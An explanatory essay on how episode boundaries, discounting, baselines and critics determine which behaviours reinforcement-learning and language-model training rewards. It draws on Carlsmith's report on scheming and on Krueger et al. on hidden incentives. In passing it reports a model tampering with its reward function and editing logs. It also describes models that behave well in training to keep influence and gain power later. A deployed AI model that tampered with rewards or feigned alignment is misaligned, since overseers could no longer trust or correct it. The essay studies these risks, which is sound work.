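# How episode boundaries, stop-gradients and credit assignment set a trained model's incentives

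## How training turns outcomes into changes in a model

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which of a system's actions should become more or less likely, based on what happened afterwards. Every training procedure scores the system's behaviour and uses the score to compute a small change (an update) to the numbers that produce that behaviour. Designers choose which scores affect the update for each action. They could score a chess program's move by the position one move later, by the result of the game, or even by the result of a whole tournament, and the program might learn a different style of play in each case.

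An action's *scored window* is the set of rewards or losses used in the update for that action. A behaviour has a *training incentive* when it raises the score used to update the model. Designers set the window, sometimes without noticing, when they decide how to divide training into episodes, how much weight to give later rewards, and where to use stop-gradients, which block part of the calculation that assigns credit.

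### Parameters, loss and gradient

A neural network is a long formula. It takes in numbers that encode an input, such as an image or a piece of text, combines them with a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, and outputs other numbers. Training is a search for parameter values that give good outputs, so it needs a numerical measure of how good an output is. The usual measure is a loss, which is lower for better outputs.

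One example is a model that multiplies its input by a single parameter, w. In the training example, the input is 3 and the right answer is 6. With w = 1 the model outputs 3, and the loss, which here is the squared error, is (3 − 6)² = 9. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the parameter changes. Here it is −18, so a tiny increase in w lowers the loss by about eighteen times that increase. Gradient descent takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.01, w moves from 1 to 1.18, the output rises to 3.54, and the loss drops to about 6.05. Gradient descent then computes the gradient again and takes another step.

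A real network has millions or billions of parameters, and its gradient is a list of such rates, one for each. The rule stays the same:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters together, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the step size. If the goal is to raise a score instead of lowering a loss, the minus becomes a plus. The rule contains nothing else, so if a consequence of the model's output doesn't affect L, the update is the same whether that consequence was good or bad.

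### Actions, rewards and episodes

Reinforcement learning deals with cases where, unlike in that example, nobody supplies the right answer and the learner has to try things and collect scores. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in the standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), defines the basic terms. The learner is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each time step the agent receives a description of the current state and selects an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and enters a new state. A trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and rewards. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In modern systems a neural network computes those probabilities, so changing its parameters changes the policy.

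One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its state is its battery level, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, return to base to recharge. Each can gives a reward of 1, and a dead battery that forces a rescue gives a reward of −3. Recharging gives no immediate reward and is valuable only because of the cans the robot collects afterwards. So a training procedure that credits each action only with the reward from the same step will never favour recharging over waiting, as long as waiting sometimes brings in a can.

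To count later rewards, the textbook defines the return, which adds up the rewards that follow an action:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the reward that comes straight after the action. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much less each reward counts than the one before it. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts at about 39 per cent of its size, and a reward a hundred steps ahead at about 0.003 per cent. At γ = 0 only R₁ counts, and the textbook calls such an agent "myopic". At γ = 1 every reward counts in full, so the sum is guaranteed to be finite only if it has an end point.

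The sum of rewards stops at the end of the episode. In the textbook sense, an episode, such as a game or a trip through a maze, runs from an initial state to a terminal state. The environment then resets to a standard starting state or to one drawn at random from a fixed set. Each new episode is defined to begin independently of how the last one ended, so an action can affect only the rewards in its own episode, and the sum includes all of them.

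But the stipulation is about the environment, and a real training set-up can violate it while its designers still use the word "episode". The updates may then respond to consequences over a longer span than the designers had in mind. The task itself also does not always determine where the boundary falls. For example, the chapter treats balancing a pole on a cart either as a series of attempts, with a reward of 1 for every step without a fall, or as one endless run, with discounting and a penalty of 1 for each fall.

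### Three ways to train a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To write, it draws one token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers of today's chatbots and coding agents usually combine several kinds of training, and the scored window differs among them.

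Pretraining uses existing text, most of it from the web. At each position, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This is about 1.39 for a probability of 25 per cent, 0.69 for 50 per cent and 0 for certainty. Gradient descent lowers the average loss over all positions. The model's predictions don't affect which token comes next in the document. A later stage, instruction fine-tuning, applies the same loss to example conversations. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that engineers mask the prompt at this stage, which means they leave the user's tokens out of the loss. The model therefore learns to write replies and gets no training in predicting questions. For the same conversation of several turns, some engineers count only the last reply in the loss and others count every reply by the assistant.

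For many requests, nobody can write down the one right answer, but people can say which of two answers they prefer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as replacing hand-written reward functions with learned preference models. People compare pairs of responses, and a separate network, the reward model, is trained to give the preferred response the higher score. The language model then responds to a prompt, the reward model gives the whole response a single score, and a policy-gradient update makes the sampled tokens more likely in proportion to the reward credited to them. Designers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Lambert describes one prompt and one completion as a complete episode, because the completion does not determine the next prompt. There is usually no discounting, so every token in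 the response shares the same score. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding, the checker can replace the reward model.

In long tasks with tools, the model is again an agent acting in an environment. It writes a command, such as a web search or code to run. The surrounding software executes the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there, perhaps for hundreds of rounds. The reward may come only at the end, for instance when the finished program passes its tests. Actions now have consequences within the episode. For example, a file that the model deletes in round 5 is still missing in round 50. Lambert notes that designers can treat such multi-turn interactions as episodes with a longer horizon. They might score the whole task once, score every round, or divide the task into pieces and score each one separately. That choice determines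 how far in advance the model can prepare for something and still be rewarded for the preparation.

### What can pay off

In all of these set-ups, an effect of the model's behaviour can reinforce that behaviour only if the effect changes a number used to update the computation or action that caused it. An action has *credit* for an effect when the effect causes the update to make that action more or less likely.

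An exercise in Sutton and Barto's chapter shows how easily a designer can miss this. A designer gives a robot a reward of 1 for escaping a maze and 0 at all other times, without discounting. After a good deal of training, the robot is no better at escaping. The likely reason is that every escape has a return of 1, whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand. The designer wanted the robot to escape quickly, but speed doesn't affect the return. With γ = 0.9, an escape on step 10 would have a return of 0.39 and an escape on step 20 only 0.14, so training would give the robot an incentive to escape sooner.

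Safety researchers worry more about the opposite case, where training rewards an effect that nobody wanted it to reward. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a content recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The system can raise its score by making better predictions or by changing its audience, for example by driving away users who are hard to predict. In the paper's terms, an incentive is *present* if the behaviour would raise performance, and *revealed* if the learner, with enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*. The incentive to drive users away may be present for years and stay hidden, because each update depends on how well the system predicted the current click, not on which users remain next month.

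Krueger and colleagues also caution that removing an incentive for a behaviour is different from forbidding it. A recommender that gets no credit for losing its difficult users can still lose them by accident, and no update will discourage it from doing so.

### What training rewards and what the network wants

A training incentive is a fact about scores and updates. Which goals the trained network has, if any, is a separate question. Suppose a robot gets a reward each time it picks up a piece of trash, and it learns to do so very reliably. It may have acquired the goal of a clean floor, the goal of getting reward, or just a set of habits triggered by seeing litter. All three could produce the same scores in training, and the updates depend on the scores.

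Alex Turner's 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that people too often assume the second of these, a network that values reward itself. On his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, such as recognising trash and moving towards it, and a trained agent will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake. In a later post he stands by most of this, citing an Anthropic experiment in which a Claude model tampered with its own reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is weak support, since tampering is only one way of pursuing reward, and he grants that nobody has a reliable test of why a model took a given action. He has also withdrawn an argument that assumed an agent would not know about reward early in training, because a language model has read about reward long before reinforcement learning starts. Gwern disagrees more broadly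 and, according to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the forum LessWrong, holds that reward is the target for a wide range of algorithms. The dispute is unresolved, but it does not affect which behaviours have a training incentive, because on either view the updates strengthen what scores well inside the window.

### Two actions, two steps

Another exercise from the same chapter involves a single choice. An agent can go left, where it gets a reward of 1 now and 0 on the next step, or right, where it gets 0 now and 2 on the next step. In the original, the agent then returns to the start and chooses again, indefinitely. In this version, the episode ends after the second step, where the agent has no decision to make.

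Let the policy have one parameter θ, with the probability of going right equal to p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0 the agent goes right half the time. If the second reward counts with weight γ, going left scores 1 and going right scores 2γ, so the expected score is

J = (1 − p) · 1 + p · 2γ = 1 + p(2γ − 1)

and its gradient with respect to θ is p(1 − p)(2γ − 1). The factor p(1 − p) is always positive. The direction of the update therefore depends on γ alone, and it flips at γ = 0.5. Starting from θ = 0, one step uphill with a step size of 1 gives:

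| Weight of the second reward (γ) | Score for left | Score for right | Probability of going right after one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.8 | 55% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 56% |

With further updates, the agent in the top row moves towards always going left, and the agents in the bottom two rows move towards always going right. The environment is the same in every row, and going right always earns more reward in total. With γ = 0, the agent would go right less often after every update even if the designers recorded the reward of 2 each time it arrived.

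## Two meanings of "episode"

Engineers often use "episode" more loosely than the textbook does, to mean any stretch of activity with a natural end and a score. Joe Carlsmith distinguishes this loose use from a stricter one in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training to gain power later. The systems he worries about have goals that extend beyond the episode, so he has to define where an episode ends.

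His *intuitive episode* is a natural-seeming unit of time that designers call an episode and reward at the end, such as a game of chess or a chatbot's conversation with one user. His *incentivized episode* is the span of time after an action in which its consequences can affect the updates. Gradient descent would never correct a model for ignoring what happens after that span.

Suppose training starts on 1 January 2023 and ends on 1 July. No update can depend on what happens after training ends, so the incentivized episode is at most six months for an action on the first day and one month for an action on 1 June. In general, the limit is T − t, where t is the time of the action and T is the time of the last update. The incentivized episode can be much shorter than this limit. If training updates a chess program based only on the result of the current game, and nothing carries over to the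 next game, the incentivized episode is one game, however long training runs.

The scored window is a set of scores, while the incentivized episode is a stretch of time. If a trading program receives one reward per trade, three months after the trade, its scored window contains one score and its incentivized episode lasts three months.

The intuitive and the incentivized episode often coincide. Carlsmith suggests that designers tend to pick units where the reward comes at the end, the environment resets, or the model has no obvious way of affecting what comes next. But someone still has to check whether these conditions hold in a given set-up.

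### A gift to tomorrow's agent

Carlsmith illustrates the difference with an agent that makes one choice a day. It can take a reward of 1 for itself, or it can give a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. The designers have decided to call a day an episode. The reward on any given day also depends on what the agent did the day before:

| | Takes today | Gives today |
|---|---|---|
| Took yesterday | 1 | 0 |
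| Gave yesterday | 11 | 10 |

In both rows, taking earns 1 more than giving that day. But over a hundred days, an agent that always takes earns 100, and an agent that always gives earns 990 (nothing on the first day and 10 on each of the others).

Whether training favours giving or taking depends on which rewards are used to update each choice. Designers who call each day an episode might update each choice on that day's reward or on the week's total. With weekly totals, giving on Monday adds 10 to the total used for Monday's update and taking adds only 1, so training favours giving. On Sundays, the reward for giving arrives too late to count, so an agent that knows what day it is has an incentive to take. With same-day rewards, tomorrow's 10 never enters the update for today's choice, so training favours taking.

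Carlsmith thinks that, for at least some algorithms, training with same-day rewards will not favour giving, even though agents that give end up with more reward overall. As he understands it, these algorithms push the agent towards the better action on its current day, rather than towards a policy that would have given it a luckier day. He calls this understanding hazy, and it draws on conversations with Paul Christiano, Ryan Greenblatt and Rohin Shah. In a similar dilemma, Krueger and colleagues found that simple agents with policy-gradient updates learn to take, although some other algorithms can learn to give.

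Designers can also reward an agent for giving without changing the daily updates. Carlsmith imagines 1,000 agents that each play 100 games of StarCraft, with ordinary updates along the way, after which the designers keep the agent that did best in the last game. If an agent could improve its last game by doing worse in early ones, this selection would put at least some pressure on it to do so, even if every gradient update were based on only one game.

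### Present, revealed and pursued

In the vocabulary of Krueger and colleagues, the incentive to give is present in all of these set-ups, because giving raises total reward. It is hidden from a learner whose updates use only same-day rewards, and revealed to one whose updates use weekly totals. They also say that a learner *pursues* the incentive if it gives and *eschews* it if it doesn't.

A learner may not pursue an incentive that training reveals to it, because it has too little capacity or data or is unlucky. Other incentives can also outweigh that one. The recommender could gain by losing its unpredictable users, but learning which articles drive them away may be too hard, or changing the interests of the users who stay may be easier.

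Developers routinely hide some incentives. A model has an incentive to memorise the answers to a test, because that would raise its score, and developers hide this incentive by keeping the test out of the training data. Hiding an incentive to change something is different from creating an incentive to preserve it. Krueger and colleagues often prefer to hide the incentive to change people's preferences rather than create one to preserve them, because they don't want a system that works to stop users from changing their minds after hearing a good argument.

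This makes it hard to find the incentivized episode by experiment, since an experiment only shows what the learner pursues. If an agent takes the 1 every day, the incentive to give may be hidden from it, or the agent may have failed to learn something that training did reward. Krueger and colleagues therefore built environments so simple that they could be confident a learner would pursue any incentive revealed to it. That confidence is hard to have about a large model in a complicated environment, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence there. Carlsmith would start with the details of the training process, which in theory should show many or all of the incentives, but he thinks experiments are important too.

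### The argument behind the incentivized episode

The reasoning that connects updates to incentives has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The update for an action depends only on certain quantities, chiefly the current parameters, the recorded action and the scores in its window.
2. Those quantities depend causally on some effects of the action and not on others.
3. So the other effects exert no direct pressure on the model. If they had turned out differently, the update for that action would have been the same.

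In one of Carlsmith's examples, designers train a model to collect as many gold coins as it can in ten minutes. Suppose they train it twice with the same random numbers, except that in the second run a thief steals all the coins at minute eleven. If the two runs produce exactly the same parameters, no update was sensitive to what happened to the coins after the ten minutes.

The first premise needs the words "for an action" because a looser version, about whether any update at all is sensitive to an effect, gives the wrong answer for the daily choice. Today's gift changes tomorrow's reward, which enters tomorrow's update, so that update is causally sensitive to the gift. But it concerns tomorrow's action, and the extra 10 arrives whether the agent then takes or gives, so the 10 by itself doesn't favour giving. The incentive to give depends on whether today's choice gets credit for the gift's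 effect on tomorrow's reward. If the agent tends to repeat itself, though, the 10 arrives mostly on days when it is giving again, and Krueger and colleagues found that some algorithms then credit giving with the 10.

The first premise can also fail because designers list too few updates, since the gradient step isn't the only thing that determines which parameters survive. Researchers also try several algorithms and keep the one that works best, a process Carlsmith calls "grad student descent". He considers it too weak, compared with gradient descent, to matter much for his purposes. That seems right for occasional choices by hand, because picking the best of eight runs supplies three bits of information, while a single gradient step adjusts every parameter. His view is less convincing for an automated procedure that copies the best models over the worst ones every few steps.

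The second premise is a claim about a particular training set-up, and it can be false without anyone noticing. Suppose designers score a coding agent each evening on the state of a shared server and use the score to update the agent on that day's actions. They may think the incentivized episode lasts one day. But if a delay in the scoring software causes Monday's update to sometimes use the server's state on Tuesday, Monday's actions can earn credit for their effects on the server on Tuesday.

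### A long-term goal that earns more now

To test his definition, Carlsmith compares a model that wants as many coins as possible in the next ten minutes with one that wants as many as possible over all time. If both collect the same number within the ten minutes, they get the same score. Training might still produce the second model, perhaps because a goal without a time limit is simpler and gradient descent tends to find simpler solutions. He doesn't count this as direct pressure, because a model with the ten-minute goal could have earned the same reward.

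He compares this with human evolution. Evolution has been running for only a few billion years, so it can't have selected anyone for the effects of their actions a trillion years from now, but some people care about what happens then. Carlsmith's report then distinguishes two ways a model might come to have goals that extend beyond the incentivized episode.

The case gets harder if the simpler goal also earns more reward. Suppose that a goal without a time limit frees some of the network's capacity for finding coins, so the model with that goal collects twelve coins in ten minutes while the other collects ten. The updates now favour the unlimited goal. Carlsmith grants that it is more natural here to say that training directly pressures the model towards the longer-term goal. He still wants to call the goal "beyond-episode", because the gradients are not directly sensitive to the times it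 concerns.

Both premises hold in this case. If a thief took all the coins at minute eleven, twelve coins would still beat ten and the updates would be the same. But Carlsmith also says that, by definition, training doesn't directly pressure the model to care about anything after the incentivized episode. The twelve-coin model is a counterexample to that claim, because the coins collected in the first ten minutes lead training to push the network towards caring about later coins. The argument shows that coins at minute eleven earn no credit, but not that training is neutral between a model that cares about those coins and one that doesn't.

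### An overseer who predicts

In another of Carlsmith's cases, the overseer scores consequences before they happen. A model acts at time 1, and the action will bring in coins at time 5. Normally the overseer waits, counts the coins, and applies the update at time 6. But an overseer who is very good at forecasting could predict at time 2 how many coins will come in, and apply the update at time 3. If the forecasts were perfect, the two updates would be identical.

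Carlsmith defines the incentivized episode by *causal sensitivity*, meaning that the consequences happen first and the update responds to them. The incentivized episode therefore extends to time 5 when the overseer waits and counts the coins, but not when the overseer forecasts the count. The two overseers may give the same updates, but their updates differ if a thief unexpectedly takes the coins at time 4. The overseer who waits finds no coins and gives a low score, while the one who forecast the coins has already applied a high score. In the second case, credit went to the forecast and to anything about the action that raised it.

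The premises hold here too, since the update depends on the forecast, and the forecast depends on the action and on what the overseer knew at time 2. But the model can still learn about time 5, because accurate forecasts give higher scores to actions that lead to more coins then. Carlsmith gives the example of a company that rewards a model immediately for decisions that look good for long-term profit. The model might learn to pursue the reward itself, but if the oversight is good enough, the policy with the highest reward could be one that actually optimises for long-term profit.

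The six-month limit therefore applies only to causal sensitivity. An overseer in 2023 can score a plan on how it is likely to turn out in 2050, and the model may learn to make plans that reach that far. Training on forecasts also lets errors persist. If an action regularly fails to produce coins, an overseer who counts the coins will give it lower scores, and the action will become less common. An overseer who forecasts will keep rewarding an action that only looks profitable until someone compares the forecasts with the results.

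### Is the concept confused?

The only comment under Carlsmith's post on LessWrong argues that the incentivized episode is a confused concept. The commenter objects mainly to the words "by definition", arguing that consequences after the whole of training are the only ones we know in advance can't exert pressure. For any shorter period, in the commenter's view, we know that the events inside the episode do the incentivizing, but this doesn't tell us what they incentivize. The commenter suggests calling it the "incentivizing episode" instead.

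If interpretability tools could find the activity inside a network that amounts to caring about the distant future, designers could reward that activity directly. Each reward would come immediately, so the incentivized episode would be very short. Carlsmith's definition would then imply that training doesn't directly pressure the model to care about later events, even though the designers had set up the training to do exactly that.

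The reader also thinks the thing to look at is how reliably a given goal goes together with good performance in the episode, not directness. Someone who keeps x small also keeps x² small, whichever of the two they control directly. Training favours long-term goals if they are more common among the models that perform well, even if good performance doesn't require them. The reader is unsure how often this happens in practice, and expects that adversarial training could sometimes overcome the pressure towards such goals.

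Carlsmith has not replied under the post, but parts of the post anticipate the objection. He admits that a precise definition might be tricky, encourages others to attempt one, and warns against assuming in advance what the incentivized episode of a given training process is.

The objection succeeds for goals. The twelve-coin model is a counterexample to the claim that training can't, by definition, push a model to care about what happens after the episode, and the interpretability example is a clearer one.

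The narrower claim about effects still holds. Updating the daily choice on same-day rewards trains the opposite behaviour from updating it on weekly totals, even in the same environment. The reader proposes, for the sake of argument, to treat the whole of training as the episode because that is the only limit guaranteed in advance, but this would erase the difference between the two procedures. We can learn that the same-day procedure has the shorter incentivized episode by reading the algorithm and checking the environment, but not from the definition alone.

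The comparison with x and x² also leaves out that directness matters when a correlation breaks. The correlation between those two numbers can't break, but the one between doing well for ten minutes and caring about the distant future can. If an effect has credit and stops raising the score, the updates stop reinforcing the behaviour behind it. If a long-term goal has only been correlated with good scores and then starts to produce terrible results after the episode, those results won't affect any update.

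### Following selection instead of time

A later account does not use a boundary in time. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay by the AI safety group Redwood Research, mostly repackages existing ideas. Its basic unit is a "cognitive pattern", a computation inside the model that influences the model's actions. A pattern is "selected" when it gains influence over what the model does. Estimating how strongly training selects for a pattern means working out what actions the pattern would lead to and how far those actions would cause it to keep its influence once the model is in use.

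The essay explains this with a causal graph for a coding agent. The agent's actions affect which tests pass and what score a reward model gives. The reward is the sum of these two, and it determines which patterns have influence after training. That influence has further consequences in the world. A pattern can aim at anything on the graph, including things far downstream of the reward. For example, a model that wants as many paperclips as possible in the distant future may pursue high reward now so that it keeps its influence and can get more paperclips later. Training would then select for the long-term goal even though the paperclips themselves never earn any credit. The reader who commented on Carlsmith's post thought the definition had ruled out this possibility.

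Whether training favours a goal can also depend on what the model is able to do, even when the scored window stays the same. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers a model whose goal is a high reward number in the log files. If its best option is to pass more tests, it raises both the logged number and the reward used in training, so training reinforces the goal. If it can edit the log without changing the training reward, it achieves the goal, but training does not reinforce that goal.

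The graph can also include decisions that developers make outside the gradient updates. Suppose developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful, to see whether it will. A model that cares only about reward accepts, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train the tendency away before release. A model that cares about keeping its influence declines. Accepting earns more reward, but the developers' response also helps determine which patterns survive.

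In the discussion under *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a reader asks whether a preference for fast computations is a built-in bias of training or a product of selection by results. The reply is that it can be either. A penalty on long answers works through the reward, while a network's fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can compute in sequence, whatever the reward. The gold-coin cases divide the same way. A model with an unlimited goal is selected for its results if it collects twelve coins instead of ten, but by a built-in bias if it ties on coins and wins because its goal is simpler.

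A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, concedes that the model leaves out how an AI's motivations might change when it reflects on them. It also stresses that two AIs can behave identically in training but very differently afterwards because their motives differ.

Another reader asks how the account applies to a model that keeps learning after release. One answer in the discussion is to pick a moment in deployment and ask what would give a pattern influence at that moment. Carlsmith's six-month example needs a similar change because it assumes a last update on 1 July. Without one, T − t has no fixed value, and the incentivized episode can be as long as the update rule allows.

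## Which rewards enter a policy-gradient update

The policy-gradient formula shows which rewards can make an action more or less likely and which cancel out. We can also use it to answer a question Carlsmith left open about the daily choice between taking 1 and giving 10.

### From expected reward to an update

Consider a single choice first. The policy picks action a with probability π(a), which depends on the parameters θ, and the action earns a reward R(a). The expected reward is

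J = Σ π(a) R(a)

where the sum runs over all the possible actions. Only π depends on θ, so the gradient is

∇J = Σ R(a) ∇π(a)

The trainer can't compute this sum directly, because it sees the reward only for the action the agent took. But the gradient of a logarithm is ∇log π = ∇π / π, so ∇π = π ∇log π, and therefore

∇J = Σ π(a) R(a) ∇log π(a)

The gradient is now an average over actions, weighted by how often the policy picks them. The trainer can estimate it by letting the agent act many times, multiplying each reward by ∇log π for the action taken, and averaging the results.

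The same trick works for a whole trajectory. The probability of a trajectory is a long product, which contains the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each new state. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms don't contain θ, so their gradients are zero and only the policy's terms remain:

∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) × (r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T) ]

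E is the average over trajectories, and rₜ is the reward that follows action aₜ in state sₜ. Training doesn't require knowledge of how the environment works.

### Why earlier rewards drop out

In this formula every action is multiplied by every reward, including rewards that arrived before the action. Those earlier rewards cancel on average. When the agent reaches state sₜ, they are already fixed numbers, and the average of ∇log π over the possible actions is

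Σ π ∇log π = Σ ∇π = ∇ Σ π = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. A fixed number times zero is zero. Put another way, a bonus that arrives whichever action the agent picks would have to make all the actions more likely at once, which is impossible.

The same reasoning applies to the daily choice with weekly reward totals. Monday's reward is part of the total that multiplies the gradient of the log-probability of Wednesday's action, but on average it makes that action neither more nor less likely.

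For the same reason, the trainer can also subtract a baseline, which is any number that doesn't depend on the action. A common baseline is the average reward the policy goes on to earn from the current state. Subtracting it leaves an estimate of the *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) lists six quantities that can multiply ∇log π, from the total reward of the trajectory to the advantage. All six give the same update on average, but some give noisier updates than others.

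*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which describes the widely used method PPO, gives the standard estimator as the average of ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) × Âₜ, where Âₜ is an estimate of the advantage. In general, the estimate has this form:

Âₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ) − b(sₜ)

The window starts at step t because rewards before that step cancel. Designers choose where it ends by setting n, the number of observed rewards, and the discount factor γ, and by deciding whether to add V(sₜ₊ₙ), a critic's estimate of the rewards after those n. The last term, the baseline b(sₜ), does not affect the window.

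### The daily choice in numbers

The agent gives with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), as before. Then ∇log π is 1 − p when it gives and −p when it takes.

With a one-day window, taking earns 1 more reward than not taking. The average update to θ is proportional to −p(1 − p), which is −0.25 at p = 0.5. This is negative for every p between 0 and 1, so the average update always pushes the policy towards taking.

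If the window also includes the next day's reward, discounted by γ, giving earns 10γ from the gift and taking earns 1. Tomorrow's agent also makes its own choice, but that adds the same amount on average in both cases. The average update becomes

p(1 − p)(10γ − 1)

The update pushes the policy towards giving when 10γ is greater than 1, so any discount factor above 0.1 is enough. At γ = 0.9 and p = 0.5, the update is +2, eight times as large as the push towards taking under the one-day window. Adding a third day changes nothing, because today's gift affects only tomorrow's reward.

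Krueger and colleagues used smaller stakes, where cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by one point on the next step, so the break-even discount factor is 0.5. They trained their policy-gradient agents at γ = 0, and the agents learned to take, as the formula predicts.

### The inherited 10

Carlsmith explains in a footnote why he isn't sure that same-day rewards favour taking. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether yesterday's agent left it a gift, and training updates it in proportion to how far the reward exceeds expectations. On a day with a gift, the reward is much higher than expected. Since giving leads to such days, training might reinforce giving, at least at first.

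The table shows this calculation for an agent that gives half the time, with a one-day window. The four cases are equally likely. The last three columns show the push on θ with different baselines, and a positive push makes giving more likely.

| Yesterday | Today | Reward | No baseline | Baseline of 5.5 | Baseline that depends on yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave | Gives | 10 | +5 | +2.25 | −0.25 |
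| Gave | Takes | 11 | −5.5 | −2.75 | −0.25 |
| Took | Gives | 0 | 0 | −2.75 | −0.25 |
| Took | Takes | 1 | −0.5 | +2.25 | −0.25 |
| **Average** | | | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| **Standard deviation** | | | 3.7 | 2.5 | 0 |

The baseline of 5.5 is the average reward, so that column matches Carlsmith's scenario. Giving does get a positive push on a day with a gift, as he says, but the agent is just as likely to take on such a day, and taking gets a slightly larger push. The inherited 10 cancels out, and the average is −0.25, the same as without it.

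The cancellation also holds if the agent gives on 90 per cent of days instead of half, even though most gifts then arrive on days when it gives again. In that case ∇log π is 0.1 for giving and −0.9 for taking, so an inherited reward of 10 contributes 1 to the update on the nine days in ten when the agent gives and −9 on the one day in ten when it takes. These contributions average to zero. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, lacks this cancellation and can learn to cooperate even with a discount factor of zero.

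In answer to Carlsmith's doubt, the inherited reward does not change the average update, provided that it is independent of today's action given the current parameters. The agent also has to sample today's action from the same policy whose log-probability the trainer differentiates, and the baseline can't depend on that action. A baseline shared between runs can violate this last condition.

Reusing old data can stop an inherited reward from cancelling out. Suppose the trainer collects samples at p = 0.5, takes a few steps that lower p to 0.4, and then reuses the samples. They still contain giving and taking in equal numbers, so an inherited reward of 10 now gives an average push of 10 × (0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4) = +1, back towards the old policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* warns that repeated steps on the plain objective are not well justified and often lead to destructively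 large changes. Its objective multiplies each sample by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, which brings the push from the inherited reward back to zero in this example.

### Noise

The three baseline choices in the table give the same average update, −0.25, but a trainer needs very different numbers of samples to estimate it. Without a baseline, the trainer must average about 220 samples before the noise shrinks to the size of the update. With a baseline of 5.5 it must average 100, and with a baseline that depends on yesterday's choice, a single sample gives the correct value. In the first two cases, an unlucky run can drift towards giving for a while, even though nothing in the window rewards giving.

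A reward inside the window can therefore add nothing but noise. If the window covers a whole week, the gradient term for an action on Monday is also multiplied by rewards on Friday that the action did nothing to change. Schulman and colleagues point out that this noise grows with the length of the task, because the effect of one action gets mixed up with the effects of all the others. They consider bias more serious, because collecting more samples averages out noise but doesn't stop a biased update from leading to a poor policy.

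Engineers have several ways to reduce noise, and some of them also move the window. Subtracting a baseline doesn't. Lowering the discount factor does.

### Discounting as a soft boundary

Schulman and colleagues want to maximise the undiscounted sum of rewards. They use γ only to reduce noise, and accept that it biases the update. They describe the bias with a response function, which is the amount by which an action changes the expected reward a given number of steps later. The advantage is the sum of these responses, each multiplied by a power of γ. As a rule of thumb, discounting drops responses that come much later than 1/(1 − γ) steps after the action, so the bias is small if the action's effects have faded by then.

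In experiments with a simulated two-legged robot, the best results came with a discount factor γ between 0.99 and 0.995. By the rule of thumb 1/(1 − γ), those values give an effective horizon of 100 to 200 steps. Each step lasted a hundredth of a second, so the robot learned to walk with a horizon of one or two seconds, though an episode could last twenty. A horizon this short works well for walking because a bad step soon leads to a fall.

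But 1/(1 − γ) is only a rough guide, because a large enough reward can affect the choice from much further away. If the gift of 10 arrives k days later instead of the next day, giving has the higher discounted return whenever 10γᵏ is greater than 1. At γ = 0.99 the rough horizon is 100 days, yet a gift that takes 229 days to arrive is still worth more than taking 1 today. Someone who relies on discounting to keep an agent from planning far ahead therefore has to know how large the distant rewards can get.

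A hard cutoff gives no weight to rewards beyond a fixed number of steps ahead, however large they are, while nearby rewards keep most of their weight. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses this cutoff in one version of its method, which trains agents on near-term rewards plus an overseer's approval.

Even with a hard cut, rewards outside the window can indirectly influence an update if the window is longer than one step. With a two-day window, Monday's update depends on Tuesday's reward. Tuesday's reward depends on how the agent acts on Tuesday, and training has shaped that behaviour using Wednesday's rewards. So Wednesday's rewards can affect which of Monday's actions does best. Farquhar and colleagues say the result is hard to predict, but they expect it to be more benign than training on the later rewards directly.

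### What a critic adds

A critic is a network that estimates V(s), the discounted future reward from a given state. A policy-gradient update can subtract V(sₜ), the estimate from before the action, which serves only as a baseline. The same update can also add γV(sₜ₊₁), the estimate from after the action, which is called bootstrapping. Because the action helps determine the next state, bootstrapping can give the action credit for rewards that nobody has observed yet.

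Both appear in the temporal-difference residual, which measures how much better one step turned out than the critic had estimated:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Schulman and colleagues combine these residuals into the generalised advantage estimator, or GAE:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ ranges from 0 to 1. At λ = 1, the critic's later estimates cancel, leaving the observed discounted rewards minus V(sₜ). At λ = 0, only the first residual remains, which contains one observed reward and the critic's estimate of the rewards that follow.

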